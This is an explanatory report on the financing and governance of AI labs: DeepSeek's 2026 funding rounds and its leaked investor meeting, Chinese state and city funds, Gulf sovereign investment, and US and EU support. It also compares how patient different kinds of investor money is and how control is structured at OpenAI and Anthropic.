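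Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed the record, but there is good evidence that it is broadly genuine. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for it. A month before the leak, one of Jiang's sources had described an online meeting in May at which Liang said DeepSeek cared only about making its models more intelligent, which is the main theme of the record. The exact wording is less reliable. The English translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, has an investor ask about a coding agent reaching the "MILES/office level", which is probably a transcription error.

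### What Liang told investors about money and chips

According to the record, Liang said that DeepSeek would buy every card it could get at a reasonable price and would like to spend the whole round within six months. Spending 50 billion yuan in six months would be faster than Tencent's capital spending in 2025, which was 79 billion yuan for the year. Liang said even the entire sum would not pay for training a model as large as the biggest American ones.

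DeepSeek started buying chips before its investors' money arrived. Citing the record, Zhang reports that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that most of the hardware had come in the previous two months. This implies that it got the equivalent of more than 10,000 such chips between about March and May. At $30,000 each, they would have cost at least $300 million, or about 2 billion yuan, which High-Flyer's reported profits could cover.

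The figure also suggests outsiders had overestimated DeepSeek's stock of chips. ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview cites a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. If the record is right, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 equivalents in early 2026. Patel may have counted chips that belonged to High-Flyer or that DeepSeek rented, or his estimate may have been too high.

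Little is known about where DeepSeek's chips came from. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably ones that American rules don't allow it to have. He gave this as a reason why bigger companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, though Huawei had allotted it 16,000. He doesn't name the chips or the seller in the quoted remark. Liang had an obvious reason not to say this in public, which makes it more credible as a private remark, but the quote comes from an unconfirmed transcript.

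Liang told investors that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters and would certainly build large ones in future, but that he hoped it wouldn't have to design chips. Because DeepSeek owns its chips, it doesn't depend on cloud companies, several of which compete with it.

Liang said DeepSeek sets its prices so that the chips serving customers earn back their cost in ten months, which he described as a sixfold return. The two figures agree if the chips last five years, six times the ten-month payback period. He thought DeepSeek could raise its prices by 50% without losing many customers, but preferred what he called a reasonable profit.

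Customers don't yet pay for most of the chips, however, because DeepSeek uses many of them for research. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that it would take in $562,027 a day, or about $205 million a year, if it billed all use of its models at R1's prices. Its actual revenue was lower. In the meeting Liang spoke of perhaps a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. He also suggested that $1 billion a year would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. That figure can't include new hardware on the scale he was planning, since the first funding round alone came to $7.4 billion. Investors were paying for the expansion, though revenue might later cover the running costs.

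As he had in 2024, Liang blamed a lack of compute for nearly every difference between Chinese and American AI. But according to Zhang, he now attributed that lack both to limits on buying advanced chips and to China investing less capital.

### The pause and the October round

DeepSeek had begun talks on a second funding round within weeks of closing the first. It was seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Reuters reported a target of up to 50 billion yuan. DeepSeek was also preparing to list on Shanghai's Star Market, an exchange for technology companies.

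In late July DeepSeek told some prospective investors that they would not sign agreements in the coming days as planned. Fan and Li's sources attributed the pause partly to Liang's frustration at online reports of his remarks. ChinaTalk adds that he reportedly delayed the listing too. A company that urgently needed cash would hardly have paused for this reason, so DeepSeek evidently still had enough money in July.

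The leak did not scare investors away. By October DeepSeek had doubled its target from 50 billion to 100 billion yuan, and it ended up raising 105.5 billion ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. According to 东方财富网, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gave two reasons for the increase: the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising, and DeepSeek worried that AI might be in a bubble. Both are reasons to raise money early, because the same cluster will cost more if chip prices keep rising, and investors may not provide the money if a bubble bursts.

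Export controls probably contributed to the rise in prices, because Chinese buyers of restricted chips have to pay whatever the few willing sellers ask. A chip shortage can therefore leave a company short of money, so the two problems that Liang separated in 2024 are hard to tell apart.

DeepSeek planned to spend the money on training, computing power and staff, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). DeepSeek is also building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to the same report.

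Company records published in November support the reported size of the round. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the investors again pooled their money, this time in a partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, and puts the company's value after the round at 615.5 billion yuan. At that valuation, 105.5 billion yuan would buy 17.1%. Tencent's roughly 9.6% share of the partnership also fits its reported contribution of 10 billion yuan.

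| | First round, May–June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | Just over 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation before the new money | About 367.5 billion yuan | About 510 billion yuan |
| Liang | 20 billion yuan | None reported |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Monolith, an investment firm | 3 billion yuan | 7.5 billion yuan |
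| State AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| All state investors | 2% of the round | 27% of the round |

Some of the new investors could also become suppliers, including the memory maker CXMT and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry. Their stakes are reportedly between 1 billion and 3 billion yuan each, far too small to finance DeepSeek's hardware the way Nvidia has supported OpenAI's. But both companies would benefit if a leading lab used Chinese chips.

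### "A single cent" from the government

Near the end of the May meeting, an investor asked whether DeepSeek had an example to follow, such as Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T. Liang answered that Bell Labs had no need to make money, but DeepSeek had to survive as a business because the government "won't give me a single cent" (The Low Down's translation).

Taken literally, this remark is hard to reconcile with the 1 billion yuan that the state AI fund put into the same round. But the fund bought shares that it expects to be worth something, so Liang could fairly say that the government was giving him nothing. ChinaTalk reads the remark as a promise to investors that DeepSeek would manage its finances carefully and not count on a rescue, which fits the question he was answering. At the time, state money was only 2% of the round, and DeepSeek could easily have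 done without it.

By October, state investors had supplied about 28.5 billion yuan of the second round, more than Liang and the state AI fund together had put into the first. The state AI fund put in only 1 billion of that. Most of the rest came from state-owned companies, including China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks, which reportedly put in 2 billion to 8 billion yuan each.

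## How does government money reach AI labs?

Some government money goes directly to labs, when a state buys their shares or products. The rest pays for chips, data centres and electricity that labs may later use. China and the Gulf states do both on a large scale. The United States and the European Union mostly support suppliers and data centres. This support helps a lab only if it gets more or cheaper compute as a result.

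### China's national funds

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invests directly in labs and holds a small stake in DeepSeek. Ma and Tan (2025) report in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* that China's industry and finance ministries set up the fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It dates from January 2025, has a 13-year term and may invest only in AI, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

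The AI fund's money was originally raised for the chip industry. Its only limited partner (an investor that supplies cash but doesn't manage the fund) is the third phase of the Big Fund, the state semiconductor fund. Zhang (2025) reports in TMTPost, a Chinese technology site, that Guozhi Investment manages the AI fund and that the third phase has 344 billion yuan in capital from 19 state shareholders, including six large state banks. Fortune (2024) reports that the Finance Ministry has the largest stake in the third phase and that investment firms linked to local governments also contributed.

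The third phase of China's Big Fund has committed about a sixth of its capital to AI companies. The rest is meant for semiconductors, which will help AI labs only if Chinese chips improve. Fortune mentions notable failures and corruption scandals in the fund's record, as well as successes.

The AI fund has been slow to invest. From company records and news reports, Sina counts about 16 investments by October 2026 and finds disclosed spending of about 5.4 billion yuan, 9% of the fund. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) counts only three direct investments, all in leading model developers:

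- about 980 million yuan in DeepSeek
- an unstated amount in Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot
- 1.4 billion yuan in Kling, the video-generation business of Kuaishou, for about 1.14%

Other national funds have different aims. The internet regulator and the Finance Ministry set up the China Internet Investment Fund in 2017. It has backed 100 companies, including six developers of large models and thirteen AI-chip businesses, and 36 of the 100 have gone public. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, uses its 26 billion yuan fund to strengthen its own supply chain. For example, it invested in a quantum-computing company that already supplied its cloud business, then began joint research with that company.

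The largest funds cover much more than AI, so labs will get only a small part of the money. Caixin Global (2025) reported that China Reform Holdings, a state investment company, planned to put about 15 billion yuan into a 51 billion yuan fund that also covers aerospace and quantum technology. Officials expect another national fund to bring in $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*.

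### City funds

A government guidance fund uses public money to draw private capital into industries that officials favour. Guangzhou launched one for AI in April 2026 with a target of 20 billion yuan. The city plans to supply a small part and attract the rest, according to *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* (Song, 2026). Officials set a guidance fund's purpose, and a manager, often a city-owned company, chooses the investments.

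Cities usually want jobs and tax revenue as well as a financial return. Many have required fund managers to invest some multiple of the city's contribution in local businesses. In January 2025 the central government told local governments not to create funds to lure companies from elsewhere, and encouraged them to relax their local investment requirements.

Chinese central and local government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries, including AI, over a decade, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. The money came from taxes, land sales and state-owned partners. These funds were more willing than private ones to invest in poorer regions and in companies that had produced little software. The companies they backed then grew faster, but this is weak evidence that the money caused the growth, because a company with little output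 can easily grow by a large percentage.

State money also reaches labs through privately managed funds. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to data cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). A lab that raises yuan from a private venture fund is probably taking some public money.

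### Who paid for Z.ai?

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, raised more than 8.36 billion yuan in eight rounds before its Hong Kong listing, according to the draft prospectus on the website of HKEX, the city's stock exchange. The prospectus also names investors and traces many of them to their ultimate owners. The largest identifiable state-linked investments were:

| Investor | Public body behind it | Amount (million yuan) |
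|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda Fund | Wuqing District, Tianjin, which supplied two-thirds of the fund | 950 |
| Zhongguancun Science City fund | Haidian District, Beijing | 500 |
| Zhuhai Huafa fund | City of Zhuhai | 500 |
| Zhihui Linghang fund | Pudong, Shanghai, which supplied nearly all of the fund | 500 |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing District, Beijing | 300 |
| Beijing AI industry fund | City of Beijing | 200 |
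| Social Security Zhongguancun Innovation Fund | National pension reserve | 200 |
| Total | | 3,150 |

These seven investors supplied about 38% of the money. Counting only Wuqing's share of the Tianjin fund lowers the figure to 34%. But the table leaves out smaller state investors and funds in which a public body controls only the manager. State investors in Hangzhou and Chengdu also announced more than 1.3 billion yuan for Z.ai in March 2025. If most of that money arrived, the state share would be closer to half.

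Announced state investments don't always match the sums in a lab's prospectus. Two Shanghai state investors promised Zhipu AI 1 billion yuan in July 2025, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025). Zhipu's prospectus shows 500 million yuan from the Zhihui Linghang fund, in which both invest. They may have planned to pay the rest later or through another fund.

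Most of the state money came late. The seven state investors supplied less than 10% of the money in Z.ai's first seven rounds, when the company relied more on private investors such as Meituan, Ant Group and Tencent. In the last round, from December 2024 to May 2025, the state investors supplied 63%, or 2.8 billion yuan. That would have covered about ten months of Z.ai's research and development at its early 2025 spending rate.

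These investors bought late, at higher prices, so they held only about 14% of the shares before the listing, compared with 33% for the founders and their partners. They had the usual venture rights, such as liquidation preferences, until the listing. The offer price was 74% above what last-round investors had paid, but Chinese law barred existing shareholders from selling for a year.

The Tianjin fund probably expected Z.ai to do business locally in return for its investment. According to the prospectus, Z.ai set up a Tianjin subsidiary in October 2024 with registered capital of 950 million yuan, the same amount that the fund invested two months later.

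A city can also support a lab that has fallen behind. Hangzhou state investors put hundreds of millions of yuan into 01.AI, the company founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). The investment would pay for only a small part of the 10,000-chip cluster priced earlier.

### Bank loans, vouchers and cheap power

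Chinese state banks own part of the Big Fund and also lend to AI companies. In January 2025, Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years to companies across the AI industry. Banks want collateral or steady income, so chip makers, data-centre operators and large internet companies can borrow more easily than loss-making labs.

The $600 million loan in the earlier example would cost $161 million a year at 3%, China's benchmark lending rate in late 2025, compared with $189 million at 10%. But most borrowers in China with good credit get low rates, so only part of this saving is support for AI.

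Labs that rent computing power can get vouchers from local governments, which cover part of their data-centre bill. Shenzhen, for example, offered up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers, covering up to half of the cost of renting compute for training, or 60% for start-ups. Each company could get at most 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), enough to rent 80 H100s for a year at $2 per GPU-hour. That would make little difference to Z.ai, which spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025. Vouchers are more useful to small developers and to local data centres with empty capacity.

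Some provinces also subsidise electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The discount partly makes up for those chips' higher power consumption. In the model of a 10,000-chip Nvidia cluster, halving the power bill would save less than $6 million a year, compared with the $28 million saved by borrowing at 3%. The saving goes to the data centre's owner, so a lab that rents benefits only if the owner lowers the rent.

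### The Gulf states

MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, has become one of the largest outside investors in American labs. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 back MGX, according to 卜, in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. In 2026 MGX closed a $49 billion AI fund, which included money from pension funds and other institutions as well as from Abu Dhabi.

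MGX invested in all three leading independent American labs in 2026. It co-led Anthropic's February round and OpenAI's March round, and took part in xAI's January round and Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). MGX supplied only part of the money in each round. It had planned to invest up to $10 billion a year across all its businesses. In October, OpenAI was in talks with UAE funds and the American asset manager BlackRock about another $30 billion, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026).

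MGX receives shares in return for its investment. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts MGX's unrealised gain on its Anthropic stake at $20 billion after Anthropic's listing. MGX also finances data centres, so it can profit from the labs' spending on compute as well as from their growth.

The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign fund, bought Anthropic shares in September 2025 and February 2026 and has also invested in xAI. Its AI subsidiary has agreed to a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, invested $3 billion in xAI early in 2026 and received SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged. Humain mainly builds data centres, and xAI had already agreed to use a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia. The $3 billion went to xAI itself and is separate from the money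 for that site, which pays for buildings and chips.

Gulf money has also gone to a Chinese lab. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, invested 213 million yuan in Z.ai in 2024.

### Investment in exchange for chips

Gulf governments also want American chips, and since October 2023 they have needed US licences to import the most advanced ones. In May 2025 the UAE agreed to finance US data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home with American chips. Bloomberg reported in October that Washington had approved some Nvidia sales after the UAE planned matching dollar-for-dollar investment. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At the price used earlier for the 10,000-chip cluster, each allotment would cost about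 $2.4 billion.

The UAE's part of the bargain is to invest in the United States, and the announced terms don't require it to buy shares in any particular lab. MGX's stakes probably still help, because they make American companies partners in the UAE's plans, and OpenAI is due to use a campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies when Anthropic listed. But MGX also had an ordinary reason to invest, since it expected the shares to rise.

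### The United States

The US government pays labs mainly as a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full amount, paid in a single year, would have been only 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Labs also offered their chatbots to civilian agencies for a dollar or less, which brought them users but almost no money.

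Faster permits can help data centres open sooner, which can be worth a lot to a lab that is short of compute, though they provide no cash. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for data centre projects that need at least 100 megawatts of new power or $500 million of investment, and to make federal land available. The Energy Department had already chosen four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

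The US government's best-known stake in the AI industry is in a supplier, Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to invest $8.9 billion for about 10% of Intel's shares, using money already awarded to the company under chip-subsidy programmes. The government took no board seat, but it can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories. Intel makes processors and wants to manufacture chips for other companies, so the investment helps labs only if it eventually increases the supply of AI chips. The government also collects money from the industry through charges on chip sales to China.

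In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make borrowing for chips cheaper, then said the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Nvidia later provided a guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus instead.

### Europe

Mistral, the French lab, has raised most of its money from private investors. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, also bought shares in that round, which raised money Mistral could spend freely. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million from a group of banks that included Bpifrance to pay for chips and a data centre near Paris to house them.

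The EU's largest plan would help pay for data centres. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The EU would cover up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, host countries would at least match that, and companies would pay the rest. In return, governments would get computing time for researchers and businesses. A lab such as Mistral could be one of the users.

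The budget looks too small for the number of chips. At the prices used for the 10,000-chip cluster, a 100,000-chip site would cost about $10.8 billion, roughly twice what the plan allows for each gigafactory. Little of the money is certain yet. Stanciuc reports that only about €1 billion of Europe's €30 billion AI programme had been committed by October 2026.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Instrument | Amount | Recipient | Main conditions |
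|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's national AI fund | Shares | 60 billion yuan, of which about 5.4 billion in disclosed investments | Labs and other AI companies | AI companies only |
| Big Fund, third phase | Shares | 344 billion yuan, including the AI fund's money | Mostly chip suppliers | Semiconductor projects |
| Chinese city funds | Shares | At least 2.95 billion yuan in Z.ai | Labs | Often local offices, jobs or spending |
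| Bank of China | Loans and other financing | At least 1 trillion yuan promised over five years | Mostly suppliers and large technology companies | Loans must be repaid with interest |
| Shenzhen vouchers | Part-payment of rent | Up to 10 million yuan per company | Small labs and, through them, data centres | Compute for training |
| Chinese provincial power subsidies | Lower bills | Up to half of the power bill | Data-centre owners | Chinese chips |
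| MGX | Shares and infrastructure finance | $49 billion fund | Labs and data centres | Terms for labs mostly unpublished |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Shares and infrastructure finance | Lab stakes undisclosed, $20 billion infrastructure venture | Labs and data centres | Terms for labs mostly unpublished |
| Humain | Shares and data centres | $3 billion in xAI | Lab, plus data centres it can use | Imported chips need US licences |
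| US defence contracts | Purchases | Up to $200 million per lab | Labs | Labs must deliver the work |
| US permits | Land and faster approval | No direct payment | Data-centre developers | Large projects |
| US stake in Intel | Shares | $8.9 billion | Chip supplier | Right to buy more if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories |
| Bpifrance | Shares and loans | Part of Mistral's €1.7 billion round and $830 million loan | Lab | The loan pays for a data centre |
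| EU gigafactories | Public co-funding | €20 billion planned, including private money | Data-centre operators | Computing time for public use |

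## Is state-aligned money more patient than venture money, and who controls the lab?

Investors call money patient when its owner can wait many years for a return. Supporters of state funding argue that it suits long-term research because a government doesn't need its money back soon. Critics reply that venture investors choose better companies and stop funding failures earlier. Each view has some evidence behind it, but the terms of a deal often matter more than whether the investor is public or private.

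### Four sources of money compared

The table shows typical terms. The required returns are rough, and individual deals vary widely.

| | Venture fund | Founder's own wealth | Parent company | State fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until repayment | About 10, plus 1 or 2 | No deadline | No deadline, but a new budget each year | 13 for China's AI fund, no fixed end for most sovereign funds |
| Required return | 20–30% a year from a successful company | Whatever the founder accepts | Around 8–12% a year | Often lower, in exchange for policy benefits |
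| Votes | Usually some, plus vetoes | Usually a majority | All of them | From none to ordinary voting rights |
| Conditions on use | Growth and a route to a listing | The founder's own aims | Usefulness to the parent's products | Often local jobs or domestic suppliers |
| Response to failure | Refuses further money, seeks a sale or demands repayment | Can continue until the money runs out | Cuts the budget, replaces managers or merges teams | Adds money to protect jobs, or demands repayment |

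China's AI fund can wait barely any longer for returns than a venture fund that uses its extensions. Sovereign funds can usually wait longer, though MGX now also manages money for pension funds, which expect a return. Liang Wenfeng's money had no deadline, but High-Flyer's profits limited how much he could spend.

Venture investors pay in stages, so they can stop funding a lab that disappoints them. An official has reasons to keep funding a failing company, since closing it eliminates local jobs and exposes a bad decision. Hangzhou's state investors backed 01.AI after it had fallen behind. They may have been patient or they may have been propping up a failure, and it will take years to find out which.

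### What is a payoff in ten years worth today?

An investor's required return determines how much a distant payoff is worth now:

value today = payoff ÷ (1 + required return)ⁿ, where n is the number of years

Suppose a lab can either do research that will bring in $1 billion in ten years or build a product that will bring in $400 million in five.

| Required return per year | Value today of $1 billion in ten years | Value today of $400 million in five years |
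|---|---|---|
| 5% | $614 million | $313 million |
| 12% | $322 million | $227 million |
| 25% | $107 million | $131 million |

Investors who require a return of 5% or 12% should prefer the long research project, while those who require 25% should prefer the product. The preference switches at about 20%. A lab with venture investors may therefore drop a long project that a parent company or state fund would support, even if everyone agrees about its prospects.

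However, much of a venture fund's high required return compensates for the labs that fail. If only one lab in three pays off, a fund that wants an average of 12% a year needs about 25% a year from the one that succeeds. Suppose the $1 billion payoff has the same one-in-three chance. A state fund that requires 5% and ignores the risk would pay up to $614 million for it, but at 5% it is worth only about $205 million once the risk is included. The fund would look patient for years, until most of its labs had failed.

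### How have government venture funds performed?

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimates Chinese government venture investment at $912 billion. It traces the investments of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of other funds, because 82% of the transactions were indirect. About $184 billion reached 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The paper measures each company's output by counting its software products.

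Before they received investment, companies chosen by private funds had produced three times as much software as those chosen by government funds, which supports the critics' view that private investors pick stronger companies. But the state-backed companies' output then grew by about 500%, faster than that of the privately backed companies. This was partly because they started from a lower base, and the privately backed companies still had the higher total at the end of 2023.

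Among companies that received both government and private money, the government fund invested first in about 71% of cases. Private funds were more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the state's choice as useful information, especially about companies with a short track record. They say the value of government connections, or corruption, may also play a part.

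These results may not apply to frontier labs. The researchers identified AI companies by searching registration records for keywords such as "big data" and "automation", and few of the 1.4 million companies they found resemble DeepSeek. At Z.ai the order was reversed, as private investors supplied most of the early money and state investors supplied most of the last round. The researchers say more evidence is needed on whether the funds' returns justify their cost.

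*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) followed 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first received venture money between 2000 and 2008. It counted a company as a success if it listed on a stock exchange or another company bought it by the end of 2009, unless the price was known to be less than investors had put in. By this measure, 18.9% of companies with some government-backed money succeeded, compared with 15.3% of those with only private money.

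Companies' performance depended heavily on how much of their venture money came from government-backed investors. Those that got less than half from these investors did better than companies with only private venture money, while those that got more than half, but not all, did worse. Companies with only government-backed money did about as well as those with only private money. To check whether government investors had simply chosen companies that would have done well anyway, the study used the supply of government venture money in each country and year, which affects a company's funding but should not depend on its quality. The pattern remained.

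Government money was steadier than private money. In years when venture money was scarce, 11.2% of newly funded companies had government-backed investors, compared with 7.4% in years when it was plentiful. The poor results of companies with mostly government money came largely from the plentiful years, when strong companies could presumably get better private offers. The benefit of a minority stake appeared only with funds that governments supported but did not own.

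In the published version, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015), the same researchers explain the successes more simply, attributing them mainly to the larger sums that companies with both kinds of investor raised. An earlier study of Canada, *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008), was less favourable. It found signs that government-backed funds displaced private money and gave companies less effective help.

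The study counts an investment as a success if the company goes public or is sold within ten years. This is an odd test of patience, because an investor that let a lab do research for fifteen years before either happened would count as a failure. The study also left out any company that raised more than $1 billion, which would exclude every lab discussed here.

### When investors demand their money back

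Chinese investors often protect themselves with a buy-back clause. If the company misses a target, usually a deadline for listing on a stock market, the investor can make the company or its founder buy back the shares. More than 90% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals have such a clause, and about two-thirds of the clauses make founders personally liable, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025*, a legal guide. The price is often the original investment plus 8% to 15% a year, according to ECGI, a European institute for research on corporate governance. At 10%, compounded annually, a founder whose company missed a five-year deadline would owe 161 million yuan on an investment of 100 million.

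Chambers concludes that these clauses have made Chinese venture funding resemble debt. State-backed investors enforce them too. Shenzhen Capital Group, a venture firm backed by the local government, issued at least 41 litigation-related notices between the start of 2023 and September 2024, 35 of them about buy-backs, according to Caixin's *China's PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024). One company that took the firm's money in 2018 had until the end of 2023 to list, which is less time than an ordinary venture fund has to return its investors' money.

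This is strong evidence that public money isn't always patient, but it doesn't show that state investors are always in a hurry. Shenzhen Capital Group had backed 1,825 projects, so the notices concerned a small part of its portfolio, although other demands may never have led to a lawsuit. One notice concerned an investment made thirteen years earlier, in 2011. The firm's managers may also have little choice, because officials can be blamed for losing public money if they don't use a right they have. Chambers reports that the government has suggested "tolerance policies" for state-backed investors, which would presumably make it safer for them to accept losses.

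The clauses rarely work as investors hope. Courts supported the investor in more than 82% of the disputes that the law firm Lifeng Partners analysed, but only 4.62% of cases ended in full repayment. When one investor demands a buy-back, others often follow for fear of being left with worthless shares, and the company may collapse. The founder's own assets are also at risk. *Chinese startups suffer as IPO freeze prompts investors to exercise redemption rights* describes a case in which Luxin Capital sued the controlling shareholder of Shandong Inlarin Technology for failing to buy back its stake.

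A founder facing this risk has a reason to avoid long research projects and prepare for an early listing, whoever the investor is. MiniMax's early investors had buy-back rights until it listed. Strong labs can avoid the problem. DeepSeek had more offers of money than it needed, so it could get both private and state-owned investors to agree not to sell for five years.

### Who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and until 2025 the nonprofit's board controlled the business. Investors had no votes on the board. On 17 November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic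 Goes Public*, 2026).

The investors won without a vote because the board needed the staff, who in turn depended on the investors. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. That deal was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

Investors later used money more openly to change OpenAI's structure. SoftBank's 2025 agreement allowed it to halve a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Ordinary shares replaced investors' rights to capped profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%.

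The Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, however small its stake becomes. Its safety committee can also stop the release of a model. These are substantial powers, but the two boards had nearly the same members at the time of the restructuring. A board that used these powers against the wishes of staff and investors could also face the same pressure as in 2023.

### Who controls Anthropic?

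Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, to choose some of its directors. Anthropic says it designed this power to grow over time and as the company raised money. By October 2026 the trust elected four of the seven directors, ordinary shareholders two, and preferred shareholders one (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

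The listing in November gave the founders more power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | At most 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
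| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly 9% of the company but control 50.1% of the general vote. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company without reducing their control. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

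Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trust is meant to help the company balance its public and commercial goals. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Their main power is to choose directors who could replace the chief executive. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees don't manage the company or set its strategy.

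It is unclear how far the trust could go against the founders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic has given formal power to the same kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board. He also thinks the trust looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. But outside shareholders can't use their votes to force the trust or the founders to put profits first.

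Investors may have had more say before the listing. According to loops, an earlier charter required either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders to approve certain decisions. A separate, unpublished agreement listed those decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether they included anything about safety or releases.

### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic had avoided investment from Middle Eastern governments before 2025. In July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message that it would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, citing a WIRED report, quotes him as conceding that this would "enrich dictators". He had previously argued that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived.

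Amodei argued that the Gulf had so much capital that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it. He was willing to accept purely financial stakes, but would refuse if investors asked for control or for important data centres in their countries. He recognised that even a stake without special rights could bring what he called "soft power" (also reported in Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). A lab that hopes an investor will put in more money in the next round has a reason not to offend that investor now.

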